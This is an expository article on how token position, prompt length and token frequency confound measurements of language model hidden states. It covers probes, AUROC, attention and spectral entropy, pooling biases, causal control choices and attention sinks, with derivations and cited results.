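# Controlling for position, length and token frequency when measuring language model activations

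## What is measured and what can confound it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer one is split into several. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to those numbers. The list after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. Di Cicco's *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) studies Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 36 layers and 2,560 numbers in each hidden state. A 500-token prompt therefore produces 18,000 hidden states, or about 46 million numbers.

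Researchers summarize a few of a model's activations to learn what it represents or whether it is about to make a mistake. But activations also change with the token's position, the length of the text and how common the token is. If the prompts a model gets wrong are longer than the ones it gets right, the activations for the two groups will differ even if nothing in them is related to the mistakes.

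Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each token's vector separately. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) describes the hidden state as the running sum of the token's starting vector and the output of every attention and feed-forward block up to that layer. Each attention block has several heads that work in parallel, and each head takes a weighted average of the information from the visible tokens, with weights that sum to one. In models that generate text, a causal mask sets the weight on every later token to zero, so token 1 draws only on itself, while token 500 draws on 500 tokens. This is one reason activations depend on position.

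Under that mask, only the last token of a prompt can draw on the whole prompt, so many researchers read activations there. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives two further reasons. The model has not generated anything yet, so its own output cannot affect the reading, and the state is one linear projection away from the scores for the first token of the answer. However, the read position then equals the prompt length, so a 60-token prompt is read at position 60 and a 600-token prompt at position 600.

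### Probes, entropies and activation statistics

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on hidden states to predict a label, such as "the code will pass its tests". The usual choice is logistic regression, which learns one weight per dimension and outputs a score *w·h + b* for a hidden state *h*. Researchers mostly grade the score by its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, write it out as a count over all pairs of one positive and one negative case:

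AUROC = (pairs where the positive case scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (all pairs)

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. AUROC needs no threshold and depends only on how the prompts are ordered. Token count, log token count and read position at the last token rank prompts identically, so each has the same AUROC when used as the only predictor.

A good AUROC shows that the label is decodable from the hidden state, but not that the model uses the information, as *How Much is Left?* (2026) points out about its own probe for remaining output length. The probe may also have picked up something correlated with the label rather than the label itself. For example, *Beyond Decodability* (2026) notes that grammatical category may be easy to recover from a hidden state simply because it correlates with word identity, so a probe for "noun" can succeed by recognizing particular words.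 A probe can likewise succeed by picking up length or frequency when these correlate with its label.

Some researchers pool over all tokens instead of reading one. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) includes a baseline that averages the hidden states of the whole prompt. Pooling also introduces length effects. A sum of positive scores grows with every token, and a maximum never falls as tokens are added. A mean avoids this growth, but means over 20 tokens vary more than means over 2,000, so groups of short and long texts can still differ. Sadeghi and Becker found that the last token separated true from false answers, and positive from negative reviews, better than max pooling did in all three of their models.

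The word "entropy" covers several quantities in this literature, and they behave differently with length. Next-token entropy describes the model's output. If *p(v)* is the probability of vocabulary item *v* coming next, then

H = −Σ *p(v)* log *p(v)*

which is zero when the model is certain and largest when every item is equally likely. The ceiling is the log of the vocabulary size, the same at every position. Its companion, surprisal, is −log *p* of the token that actually came. The indexing needs care here, because a hidden state at token *t* may carry the entropy of the distribution that token *t* came from, the surprisal of token *t*, and the entropy of the prediction for *t* + 1. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) probes for these separately. Length enters once somebody adds the entropies up over a whole answer, since longer answers accumulate more. The usual remedy is to divide by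 the number of tokens.

Attention entropy is the entropy of the weights that an attention head places on the visible tokens. Its maximum is log *N* for *N* visible tokens, so it rises from about 2.3 at position 10 to 6.9 at position 1,000 (in natural logs). *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides by log *N* to remove this growth, but the division can also introduce a dependence on position that the raw entropy didn't have. For example, a head that always spreads its weight evenly over the same four tokens has a raw entropy of log 4, or 1.39, at every position, while its normalized entropy falls from 0.60 at position 10 to 0.20 at position 1,000. The paper also ranks tokens within each response, which at least avoids comparing magnitudes across responses of different lengths.

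Li and colleagues compute attention entropy after averaging the weights over heads, whereas *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) computes it for each head and then averages the results. The first method never gives a smaller value than the second. Attention entropy is also distinct from next-token entropy. Li and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.19 between the two over 97,995 response tokens.

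Spectral entropy describes a whole set of hidden states. The researcher stacks the vectors of a prompt's *T* tokens into a matrix and computes its singular values σⱼ, which measure how far the set extends along each of its main directions. With *p*ⱼ = σⱼ² / Σσ², the formula is again −Σ *p*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ. A low value means a few directions account for nearly all of Σσ². Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) note in *Layer by Layer* that the number of nonzero singular values cannot exceed the smaller of the number of tokens and the number of dimensions. Most prompts have fewer tokens than the hidden state has dimensions, so their maximum entropy is log *T*, which is about 3.0 for 20 tokens and 5.3 for 200.

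A single position can also dominate spectral entropy. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, tracked six models and found that the norm of the first token's vector grows by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in the middle layers. This token is usually a special marker for the beginning of the text. One direction then accounts for almost all the variance, so spectral entropy drops below 0.5 bits. If the first token is included, the measurement at those layers mostly reflects that token.

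Activation statistics are the simplest family of measurements. The norm of a hidden state is its magnitude, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Variance measures how widely the entries of a hidden state, or the values of one entry across tokens, spread around their mean. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two hidden states divided by the product of their norms, so it compares direction and ignores magnitude. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* adds drift, the norm of the difference between a token's hidden states at consecutive layers. These statistics can be confounded even though computing them requires no training. The first token's unusually large hidden state affects a norm just as it affects a spectral entropy.

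### How the three factors become tied together

Token position is a token's place counted from the start of the text. Prompt length is the number of tokens in the prompt. Token frequency is how often a token occurs in the training text, or in a reference corpus, since few outsiders can search the training text. These three variables are correlated in ordinary datasets, though a researcher could in principle vary each one separately.

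When activations are read at the last token, position equals prompt length. Length also tends to correlate with the label, because the two classes of prompt usually come from different sources. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) studies probes meant to distinguish test questions from casual requests. Its test prompts had a median length of 248 characters, and its casual prompts 113. At roughly four characters per English token, the typical readings are near positions 60 and 30, so a probe could score well by detecting position. The study controlled for this by sampling casual prompts to match the length distribution of the test prompts.

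Token frequency varies with text length because longer texts contain different words. A one-line request uses mostly everyday vocabulary, while a long technical problem also contains names, symbols and technical terms. The tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) strengthens this relationship by splitting rare words into several tokens. If two texts have the same number of words, the one with rarer words therefore has more tokens and a later read position.

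Holding the last token constant only partly controls for token frequency, because earlier words still affect that token's activations through attention. Wang and colleagues' probe reads activations at the end of each sentence, where the token is generally a punctuation mark, so its frequency hardly varies. To produce ungrammatical sentences for training, they inserted one to five random tokens, deleted one to five, or shuffled a window of five. Insertions and deletions probably offset each other in average length. But the inserted words in the printed examples include "Democratization" and "Krenz", and if such words are typical, rarity correlates with the ungrammatical label. The probe also beat string probability on BLiMP, a set of human-curated sentence pairs that differ only minimally, which suggests that it detects more than rarity.

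### What length alone can achieve

It takes surprisingly little difference in length to produce a respectable score. Suppose that prompt lengths in both classes follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ, and that the means lie *d* standard deviations apart (statisticians call this *d* Cohen's d). Draw one prompt from each class. The difference between their lengths is itself normal, with mean *d*σ and standard deviation σ√2, because the variances add. The chance that the prompt from the longer class really is the longer one is therefore

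AUROC = Φ(*d* / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model* derives the same result, along with a version for unequal variances that replaces σ√2 with the square root of the sum of the two variances.

If failed tasks average 557 tokens and solved tasks 500, with a standard deviation of 100 in each class, then *d* is 0.57, *d*/√2 is 0.40, and Φ(0.40) is about 0.66. The two distributions overlap heavily, with 28% of the solved tasks longer than the average failed one, so a plot of these lengths would alarm few people. Length alone gives 0.76 at *d* = 1 and 0.92 at *d* = 2.

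The 0.66 is realistic. Di Cicco gave Qwen3-4B 444 programming tasks and trained a probe on the last prompt token to predict whether the model's first attempt would pass. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.881, and the token count alone reached 0.657. The paper doesn't report the mean or spread of length for each class, so the *d* of 0.57 is only implied by the formula, which assumes normal distributions, and real prompt lengths tend to be skewed. The formula also assumes that the classes differ only in mean length. If they had the same mean but different spreads, raw length would give an AUROC of 0.5, but a more flexible classifier could still use the difference. Di Cicco checked for this by fitting a random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network to the token count, and none did better than 0.657.

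### Confounds, mediators and colliders

Whether the 0.657 correlation is a nuisance depends on how length came to be related to failure, which we can't determine from the correlation alone. Epidemiologists have clear terms for this problem. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, start from the observation that people with more bookshelves have less gum disease. The shelves have no effect on gums, but social position confounds the comparison because it influences both how many books people own and how often they see a dentist.

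For the test questions and casual requests above, the corresponding diagram looks like this, with arrows running from cause to effect:

label ← source of the prompt → prompt length → hidden state

The label has no causal effect on the hidden state, but the two correlate because the prompt's source affects both. The source affects the hidden state through prompt length, so controlling for length blocks this path even though length is not itself the common cause. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) classifies such variables as good controls.

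A mediator sits in a different place:

difficulty → prompt length → hidden state

Some hard problems take longer to state because they involve more conditions, cases or definitions. Length is then part of how difficulty reaches the model, so removing everything related to length also removes some of the difficulty. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) gives an example from patient descriptions that language models wrote from a graph of the patient's thinking. Controlling for word count left 92.4% and 93.7% of the graph's effect on two of the measured items, but removed 65% of its effect on a third, the patient's sense of threat. The paper's explanation is that describing threat more richly takes more words, so cutting the text to equal length would cut the threat. That seems right for this item, but anyone whose effect vanishes under a length control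 could offer the same explanation, so it needs an argument each time.

Di Cicco's tasks could fit either diagram. If the harder tasks have longer statements because they are harder, then some of the 0.657 reflects difficulty itself, and controlling for length removes that signal and makes the probe look weaker than it should. The control is right under both diagrams for the narrower claim that hidden states predict failure better than a token count does.

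Output length creates the same ambiguity. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), the number of hedges such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3-8B's answers predicted correctness on a set of mathematics problems with an AUROC of 0.807. After residualization, which subtracts what a regression on output length predicts, the AUROC fell to 0.474, so the hedges added no predictive information beyond length. But length tracks difficulty on open-ended problems like these, so someone who only wants a warning that an answer is wrong can use length just as well.

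A collider is a common effect of two variables, and controlling for it creates a correlation that was not there before. Imagine a set of transcripts in which prompt length has nothing to do with difficulty, but harder questions get longer answers. A careful researcher decides to keep only transcripts of about 1,000 tokens in total:

prompt length → total length ← answer length ← difficulty

When examples are matched on the combined length of prompt and answer, longer prompts come with shorter answers. Short answers go with easy questions, so prompt length predicts difficulty, and a probe at the last prompt token can use prompt length to predict difficulty too. Matching on total length therefore creates a length confound. This can happen without a regression because, as *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains, selecting which cases enter a study can amount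 to conditioning on a collider.

"Control for everything" is poor advice, even for a cautious researcher, because too much control can inflate an effect as well as shrink it. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) show this in *Not always towards the null* with a simulation of education and breast cancer. Higher education raised absolute risk by 2 percentage points overall, but adjusting for smoking, a mediator, raised the estimate to 13 points. In the simulation, education lowered risk by reducing smoking and raised it by other routes, and the adjustment removed only the protective route. A length control could inflate a finding about activations in the same way if length and content affected the measurement in opposite directions. *Statistical Control Requires Causal Justification* recommends that psychologists propose and defend a causal structure before choosing their control variables.

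### The same factors in research on human readers

Psychologists faced these problems decades before researchers began probing language models. Eye-tracking experiments record where readers look and for how long. Their measures include the duration of the first fixation on a word, gaze duration (the sum of all fixations on the word during the first pass), the chance of skipping the word, and returns to earlier text. ERP experiments record voltage at the scalp and average it over many presentations, aligned to the moment the word appears. The best-known response is the N400, a negative deflection that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word that does not fit, such as the last one in "I drink coffee with milk and socks", an example from *Measuring brand association strength with EEG*.

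Both methods produce one measurement per word as a sentence unfolds, much as a language model produces one hidden state per token, and every word has a length, a frequency and a position in the sentence. Readers fixate more briefly on words that are shorter, more frequent and more predictable. *Joint effects of individual reading skills and word properties* calls length, frequency and predictability the "big three" factors of the field. Frequent words also tend to be short, so it is hard to study one factor without the others. Fu, Liversedge and colleagues (2024), in *Word length and frequency effects in natural Chinese reading*, observe that longer words had always been more visually complex as well, and they separated the two by controlling the number of strokes in Chinese characters.

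Word length in these studies means the size of a single word, so it does not correspond to prompt length. A word's ordinal position is a closer parallel, and in ERP studies the effect of word frequency can depend on it. *On the predictability of event boundaries in discourse* summarizes work by Van Petten and Kutas, who found that rare words produced a larger N400 only near the beginning of a sentence. *Electrophysiology Reveals the Neural Dynamics of Naturalistic Auditory Language Processing* reports a weak version of the same pattern over an entire story, with the effect of frequency fading as the story goes on. An analysis that subtracts one fixed effect for frequency and another for position would miss this dependence.

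## Derivations of position and length effects

Some position and length effects follow from a transformer's arithmetic alone, so they appear even in a network with random weights and random input tokens.

To update the token at position *t*, an attention head computes a query vector from that token, and a key vector and a value vector *v*ᵢ from each of the *t* visible tokens. Each visible token's score is the dot product of its key with the query. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by the sum of the exponentials, which gives the weights *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ. The head's output is *o* = Σ *a*ᵢ*v*ᵢ.

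### Attention as averaging

Suppose a head weights all *t* visible tokens equally, and consider a single entry of the value vectors. Let that entry have mean zero and variance *s*² for every token, independently of the other tokens. The variance of the sum is *ts*², and dividing the sum by *t* divides its variance by *t*²:

Var(*o*) = *ts*² / *t*² = *s*² / *t*

The output at position 1,000 therefore has a hundredth of the variance of the output at position 10. A probe that can detect the variance can estimate the position, even if the network has no positional encoding.

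Designers normally supply position information through a position encoding, because attention without a mask treats a text as an unordered collection of tokens. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, left the encoding out. Their model with 1.3 billion parameters predicted text almost as well as one with learned encodings, and a probe on its middle layers recovered each token's position about as accurately as a probe on the model with learned encodings. They conjectured that the causal mask lets a model count the tokens before the current one. A model trained without a mask or an encoding failed to learn, which supports this conjecture.

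Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, described a mechanism by which a token's position affects the variance of its activations. They analyzed a model with random weights of standard deviation σ = 0.02 and *d* = 768 entries per vector. Layer normalization first rescales each token's vector to mean zero and variance one. The attention scores then have a variance of only 0.0079, so the softmax produces nearly equal weights. The value vectors are independent because the inputs are. For the token at position *t*, averaging the value vectors up to that position and applying the output matrix gives a variance of *d*²σ⁴/*t*, or about 0.094/*t*.

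This signal survives the next layer normalization. After the first attention block, a hidden state is the sum of the token's own vector, which has variance 0.0004, and the attention output. By the formula, the attention output supplies 96% of the variance at position 10 and 32% at position 500. Normalization fixes the total variance but preserves these proportions.

The 1/*t* rule assumes equal weights, independent value vectors and a mean of zero. With unequal weights the variance is *s*² Σ *a*ᵢ², so it does not shrink for a head that puts all its weight on one token. If the weights are equal but every pair of value vectors has correlation ρ, the variance is *s*²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*t*]. At ρ = 0.1 the variance falls from 0.19*s*² at position 10 to 0.10*s*² at position 1,000, a factor of 1.9 instead of the 100 expected under the 1/*t* rule. Averaging does not remove a non-zero mean, so the output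 settles near that mean.

Training breaks these assumptions more in some layers than in others. When Chi and colleagues trained a model without position encodings on web text, its lowest layer still followed the 1/*t* curve closely, while higher layers departed from it. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, trained small models on tasks such as reversing a string of digits. Hidden-state norms tended to fall with position before training, but often did not follow that order afterwards. In one trained example, the norms in the last layer rose with position instead.

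Zuo and colleagues found a more persistent effect of position on cosine similarity. In the last layer of their trained models, a token's hidden state was more similar to that of the nearer of two earlier tokens in 76% to 85% of comparisons. Uniform averaging would produce a similar pattern, because averages over the first *t* and the first *t* + *k* tokens share *t* terms. If the averaged vectors are independent and have many dimensions and mean zero, the cosine similarity between the two averages is about √(*t*/(*t* + *k*)). That is 0.71 for positions 10 and 20 but 0.995 for positions 1,000 and 1,010. Neighboring states can therefore become more similar later in a text even if its content develops in the same way throughout.

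Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025), in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, checked the variance rule in Llama-3.2-1B by tracking one entry of the first layer's attention output across 100 inputs of each length. For random tokens without position encoding, the standard deviation fell roughly as 1/√*t*, as the derivation predicts. It also clearly fell for real sentences with position encoding, which violate the independence assumption. In a separate one-layer model, layer normalization after attention stabilized the overall variance of each vector, but individual entries still varied less across longer inputs. Normalizing hidden states before training a probe may therefore leave a length effect.

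Llama and many other current models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. For fixed query and key vectors, the score then depends only on the distance between two tokens. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, show how absolute position returns through the softmax. If the score at distance *k* is *f*(*k*), and positions count from zero, the weight that token *i* gives to token *j* is

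*a*ᵢⱼ = exp *f*(*i* − *j*) / Σₖ exp *f*(*k*), with *k* running from 0 to *i*

The denominator gains a term with each position. If exp *f* halves with every step of distance, a token's weight on itself is 1 at the first position, 0.67 at the second, 0.52 at the fifth and about 0.50 from the tenth on. If all scores are equal, the weight at position *t* is 1/*t*, so it keeps falling.

Ruscio and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in three trained models' attention scores was explained by absolute position, after accounting for distance. Most of the effect fell in the first five positions, and little remained beyond the first 25. By removing the mask, they estimated that it accounted for 80% of the effect in the first five positions for a Qwen model, 62% for Llama and 49% for Mistral. They attribute the remainder to position information already in the hidden states. These shares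 are approximate because removing the mask also changes the hidden states. The 25-token range applies only to attention scores, and other measurements can keep drifting well past it.

### Bounds on attention entropy

The ceiling on attention entropy follows from the concavity of the logarithm, which means that an average of logs never exceeds the log of the average:

H = Σ *a*ᵢ ln(1/*a*ᵢ) ≤ ln Σ *a*ᵢ(1/*a*ᵢ) = ln *t*

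The bound is in nats, the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms, and it holds for any model, trained or not. But an upper bound does not force the entropy to rise. For example, if a head always attends to one token, its entropy stays at zero.

A lower bound that grows with text length eventually forces attention entropy up. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove that if a head's highest and lowest scores differ by at most δ, no weight can exceed *e*^δ/*t*, where *t* is the number of tokens it attends over. Every ln(1/*a*ᵢ) is then at least ln *t* − δ, and so is their weighted average, the entropy. They also prove that δ is bounded in any transformer with a finite vocabulary, so a head that can see the whole text must eventually spread its attention as the text gets longer.

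The floor on entropy may not take effect until the context is very long. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, Veličković and colleagues found an average δ of 5.69 across the heads of Gemma 2B, a small Google model. With that spread, entropy must be at least 2.6 nats at position 4,000, but at position 100 the floor is negative and so has no effect. For the head with the widest spread, 14.78, the floor would stay negative until about 2.6 million tokens.

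Dividing the entropy by its maximum, ln *t*, puts every position on a scale from 0 to 1. Some such normalization is needed when the number of visible items differs greatly. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) applies it to a transformer for tabular data, where attention runs over 4 blocks of columns in one dataset and 35 in another, so the maximum entropies differ by a factor of about 2.6.

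Entropy divided by ln *t* falls with position for a head that always attends to the same four tokens, as in the earlier example, but rises for a head whose scores are independent and normal with a standard deviation of one. For the second head, the entropy is close to ln *t* − ½ when *t* is large, so the normalized value is 0.89 at position 100 and 0.93 at position 1,000. Subtracting ln *t* instead would largely remove the position effect for this head but introduce one for the head with four fixed tokens. Comparing tokens at the same position avoids having to choose between dividing and subtracting. In their study of attention entropy in reasoning models, Li and colleagues also checked their results by repeating the analysis with raw, top-*k* and fixed-position versions, which separated their token groups in the same way.

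Averaging attention weights over heads before computing the entropy adds a position effect. Two heads that each attend to a single, different token both have zero entropy, but their averaged weights have an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. With 32 heads the excess can reach ln 32, or 3.47 nats, but at position 4, where only four tokens are available, it cannot exceed ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Averaging weights over texts, which *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* warns against, causes the same excess. Computing each entropy before averaging avoids it.

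### Spectral entropy and the number of tokens

A set of *t* hidden states with *d* dimensions has at most min(*t*, *d*) non-zero singular values, so by the concavity argument its spectral entropy is at most ln min(*t*, *d*). For hidden states with 2,560 dimensions, this maximum rises until the text reaches 2,560 tokens, then stays at 7.85 nats. Hidden states would reach it only if their variance were equal in every available direction, and those of trained models are far from that.

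Length also matters well below the cap, because a small sample misses some of the directions in which hidden states vary. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, work this out for the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variance along one direction. It equals 50 when the variance lies evenly along 50 directions, and its logarithm is a close relative of spectral entropy. For *P* sampled inputs and *Q* sampled dimensions, they derive

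1 / measured ratio ≈ 1/*P* + 1/*Q* + 1 / true ratio

A researcher who records all dimensions can drop the 1/*Q* term. If the true ratio is 50, the measured value is about 14 with 20 tokens, 40 with 200 and 49 with 2,000. The shorter text appears to use fewer directions only because it has fewer tokens to sample.

The formula assumes independent samples with similar norms, measured around their mean. Tokens from one text violate these assumptions, because neighboring tokens have similar vectors and the first token's vector can have a very large norm. Chun and colleagues also give a corrected estimator, which averages only over products of distinct inputs and dimensions. It stayed stable across sample sizes on language model activations, but it also assumes independent samples. When each sample consists of tokens from a single text, it therefore seems safer to draw the same number of tokens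 from each text.

Dividing by ln *t* can overcorrect. In the example with 50 directions, the log of the measured ratio, divided by ln *t*, falls from 0.89 at 20 tokens to 0.70 at 200. In Pythia-410M, an open research model, however, Skean and colleagues found that raw spectral entropy rose with prompt length and that the normalized value also rose, but more slowly. Sampling from a fixed set of directions would not make the normalized value rise. Longer prompts may really contain more varied hidden states, or the first token's outsized vector may account for a smaller share of the variance as the number of tokens grows.

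### Sums, means and maxima

If a detector sums *t* independent token scores, each with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the total has mean *t*μ and standard deviation σ√*t*. The mean grows faster than the standard deviation, so even when μ is small but nonzero, length can eventually be inferred from the sum. With μ = 0.1σ, the sum has mean 2σ and standard deviation 4.5σ over 20 tokens, and mean 200σ and standard deviation 45σ over 2,000 tokens.

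Activations inside a transformer can easily have non-zero means. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, point to GELU, a function in the feed-forward blocks that passes large positive inputs and nearly blocks large negative ones. For standard normal inputs, its average output is 1/(2√π), or about 0.28, so each token adds a small constant component to the sum. They use this to explain why sentence length can be decoded from an untrained GPT-2. Removing the mean would not fully remove the length effect, because the norm of a sum of zero-mean vectors still grows as √*t*.

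Mean pooling divides the sum by *t*, so its expected value is μ at every length. Its standard deviation is σ/√*t*, for the same reason that uniform attention loses variance. A fixed threshold is therefore harder to exceed for long texts than for short ones. If a detector flags texts whose mean score exceeds μ by more than 0.5σ, and the scores on harmless texts are normally distributed, it flags 13% of harmless texts with 5 tokens, 1.3% of those with 20, and practically none with 200.

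Maximum pooling has the opposite bias, with longer texts producing more false alarms. A text of *t* tokens stays below a threshold *u* only if all its tokens do, so for independent standard normal scores the false-alarm rate is 1 − Φ(*u*)^*t*. At *u* = 3, that is 2.7% for 20 tokens, 24% for 200 and 93% for 2,000.

The expected maximum *M* rises much more slowly than the alarm rate. For any positive number *c*, *e*^(*cM*) is at most the sum of *e*^(*cx*) over the *t* scores *x*. Each term in that sum has expected value *e*^(*c*²/2). Taking logs, and using concavity once more, gives

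E[*M*] ≤ (ln *t*)/*c* + *c*/2

The right side is smallest at *c* = √(2 ln *t*), where it also equals √(2 ln *t*). For independent scores, the expected maximum approaches this bound slowly. It is 1.54 for 10 tokens, where the bound is 2.15, and 3.24 for 1,000 tokens, where the bound is 3.72. The false-alarm rate rises so steeply because a normal distribution has thin tails, so a small increase in the typical maximum is enough to push it past the threshold.

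Maximum pooling can also inflate an AUROC. If wrong answers have 400 tokens, right answers have 200, and the scores are pure noise, the highest of the 600 scores in a pair of one wrong and one right answer is equally likely to fall on any token. It falls in the wrong answer with probability 400/600, so without ties the AUROC is 0.67 for any distribution of the scores. On the same texts, sum pooling of normal scores with μ = 0.1σ gives 0.79, and mean pooling gives 0.5.

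Scores from trained models are rarely independent. If they came in runs of ten identical values, 2,000 tokens would behave like 200 independent ones, and the maximum would rise less. But heavy tails make the maximum grow faster than √(2 ln *t*). For independent normal scores, a 5% false-alarm rate requires a threshold of 2.80 at 20 tokens, 3.47 at 200 and 4.05 at 2,000. For real scores, it makes more sense to set the threshold using harmless texts of similar length.

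### Total and per-token entropy

Uncertainty about a whole answer also accumulates. Santoso, Fadil and colleagues (2026), in *Isotropic Yet Undecodable*, write out the chain rule for a sequence *C*₁, …, *C*ₜ in which each symbol has *K* possible values:

H(*C*₁, …, *C*ₜ) = Σ H(*C*ᵢ | *C*₁, …, *C*ᵢ₋₁) ≤ *t* ln *K*

The entropy of a token sequence is the sum of each token's entropy given the tokens before it. No term in this sum can be negative, so an extra token never lowers the total. This holds even when tokens depend on each other, because each term already conditions on the earlier tokens. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the maximum total rises by 11.9 nats per token. Summed surprisal also never falls as tokens are added. It equals minus the log probability of the whole answer, so a detector that flags improbable answers tends to flag long ones.

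The average entropy per token need not grow with length, but it can still depend on it. Suppose a model has 6 nats of entropy at the first token and 2 nats at every later one. The total is 24 nats for 10 tokens and 204 for 100, while the average falls from 2.4 to 2.04. The model looks more confident in the longer answer only because the first token has less weight in the average. Comparing the same range of tokens in each answer removes this difference. Where uncertainty about length itself matters, Santoso and colleagues separate it using H(*C*) = H(*L*) + H(*C* | *L*), where *L* is the length.

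### Direction of each bias

The directions below assume that the content stays comparable as the text grows.

| Measurement | Effect of a later position or longer text | Simplest correction |
|---|---|---|
| Variance or norm of attention output | Falls, as 1/*t* for variance under uniform attention | Compare at the same position |
| Cosine similarity of tokens a fixed distance apart | Rises under uniform attention | Match position as well as distance |
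| Raw attention entropy | Ceiling rises as ln *t* | Compare at the same position, or divide by ln *t* |
| Attention entropy divided by ln *t* | Rises or falls, depending on the head | Compare at the same position |
| Spectral entropy | Usually rises; ceiling is ln min(*t*, *d*) | Sample equal numbers of tokens |
| Sum-pooled score | Moves by μ per token, and spread grows | Divide by *t* |
| Mean-pooled score | Average stays put, spread narrows | Set thresholds by length |
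| Maximum-pooled score | Rises, roughly as √(2 ln *t*) for normal scores | Set thresholds by length |
| Total next-token entropy or surprisal | Rises | Divide by the number of tokens |
| Per-token entropy or surprisal | Can move either way | Compare the same range of tokens |

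## Measured effects of position and length in trained models

In most trained language models, the largest position effect is at the first token, and the derivations above do not predict it. Many attention heads put much of their weight on the first token regardless of what it is, a pattern called an attention sink. The first token's unusually large norm in the middle layers comes from a few extremely large entries, known as massive activations.

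Researchers have reported unusually large hidden-state entries since 2021. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao et al., 2024) described attention sinks, and *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Mingjie Sun et al., 2024) linked them to these large entries. Studies from 2025 and 2026 explain how both arise and how they distort other measurements.

### Attention sinks and massive activations

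*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the mechanism in Llama and Qwen models. The first token can attend only to itself, so each early attention block applies the same linear map to it in every prompt. These maps steer its hidden state toward a particular direction *s*. One or two early feed-forward blocks then produce outputs of roughly λ(*s·h*)² in a few entries, where *h* is the normalized hidden state and λ is very large. These huge values stay in the running sum until late blocks cancel them with values of the opposite sign.

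Massive activations depend on a token's position and hardly at all on the word. Sun and colleagues placed every vocabulary item of seven models in the first position, and between 98.4% and 99.9% of the items developed massive activations there. The same items rarely did so later in a text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that massive activations appear abruptly in one layer and that their direction stays stable in later layers.

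Massive activations distort cosine similarity. In Llama 2 7B, the hidden states of tokens with massive activations differed before the block that amplifies those activations, but afterwards their cosine similarities approached 1. A few very large entries dominate these vectors, so two of them look almost identical even if their other entries differ.

Spectral entropy tends to fall in the layers where the first token's norm rises. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran about 7,500 grade-school mathematics problems through six models and found an average correlation of −0.9 between the layer-to-layer changes in the two quantities. Code, web prose and competition mathematics gave very similar curves.

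They also prove that the leading direction accounts for at least *M*/(*M* + *R*) of Σσ², where *M* is the squared norm of the first token's hidden state and *R* is the sum of the squared norms of all the others. This caps the spectral entropy. If the first token's norm is 100 times that of every other token, this minimum is 98% in a 200-token text, and spectral entropy cannot exceed 0.29 bits out of a possible 7.6. In a 2,000-token text, the minimum falls to 83% and the cap rises to 2.5 bits. Longer prompts can therefore have higher spectral entropy even if their later tokens are no more varied. At a norm ratio of 1,000, the cap is only 0.04 bits for 2,000 tokens, so differences among the other tokens can barely change the measurement.

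An intervention supports the causal reading. In Llama 3 8B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first feed-forward block's contribution to the first token. The first token's norm then stayed within a factor of two of the other tokens' norms, spectral entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02, and no attention sinks formed. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive activations in several stages, and the researchers had to remove all of these stages to eliminate the compression.

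However, attention sinks can exist without massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each and varied the normalization. Perplexity in the table is the exponential of the average surprisal, so lower is better.

| Normalization | Largest activation | Share of heads with a sink | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each block (the usual design) | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
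| Before and after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| After each block, and on queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| A bounded function applied to each entry | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |

A new model can therefore have a sink even if its norms are normal, so a researcher has to check for each separately.

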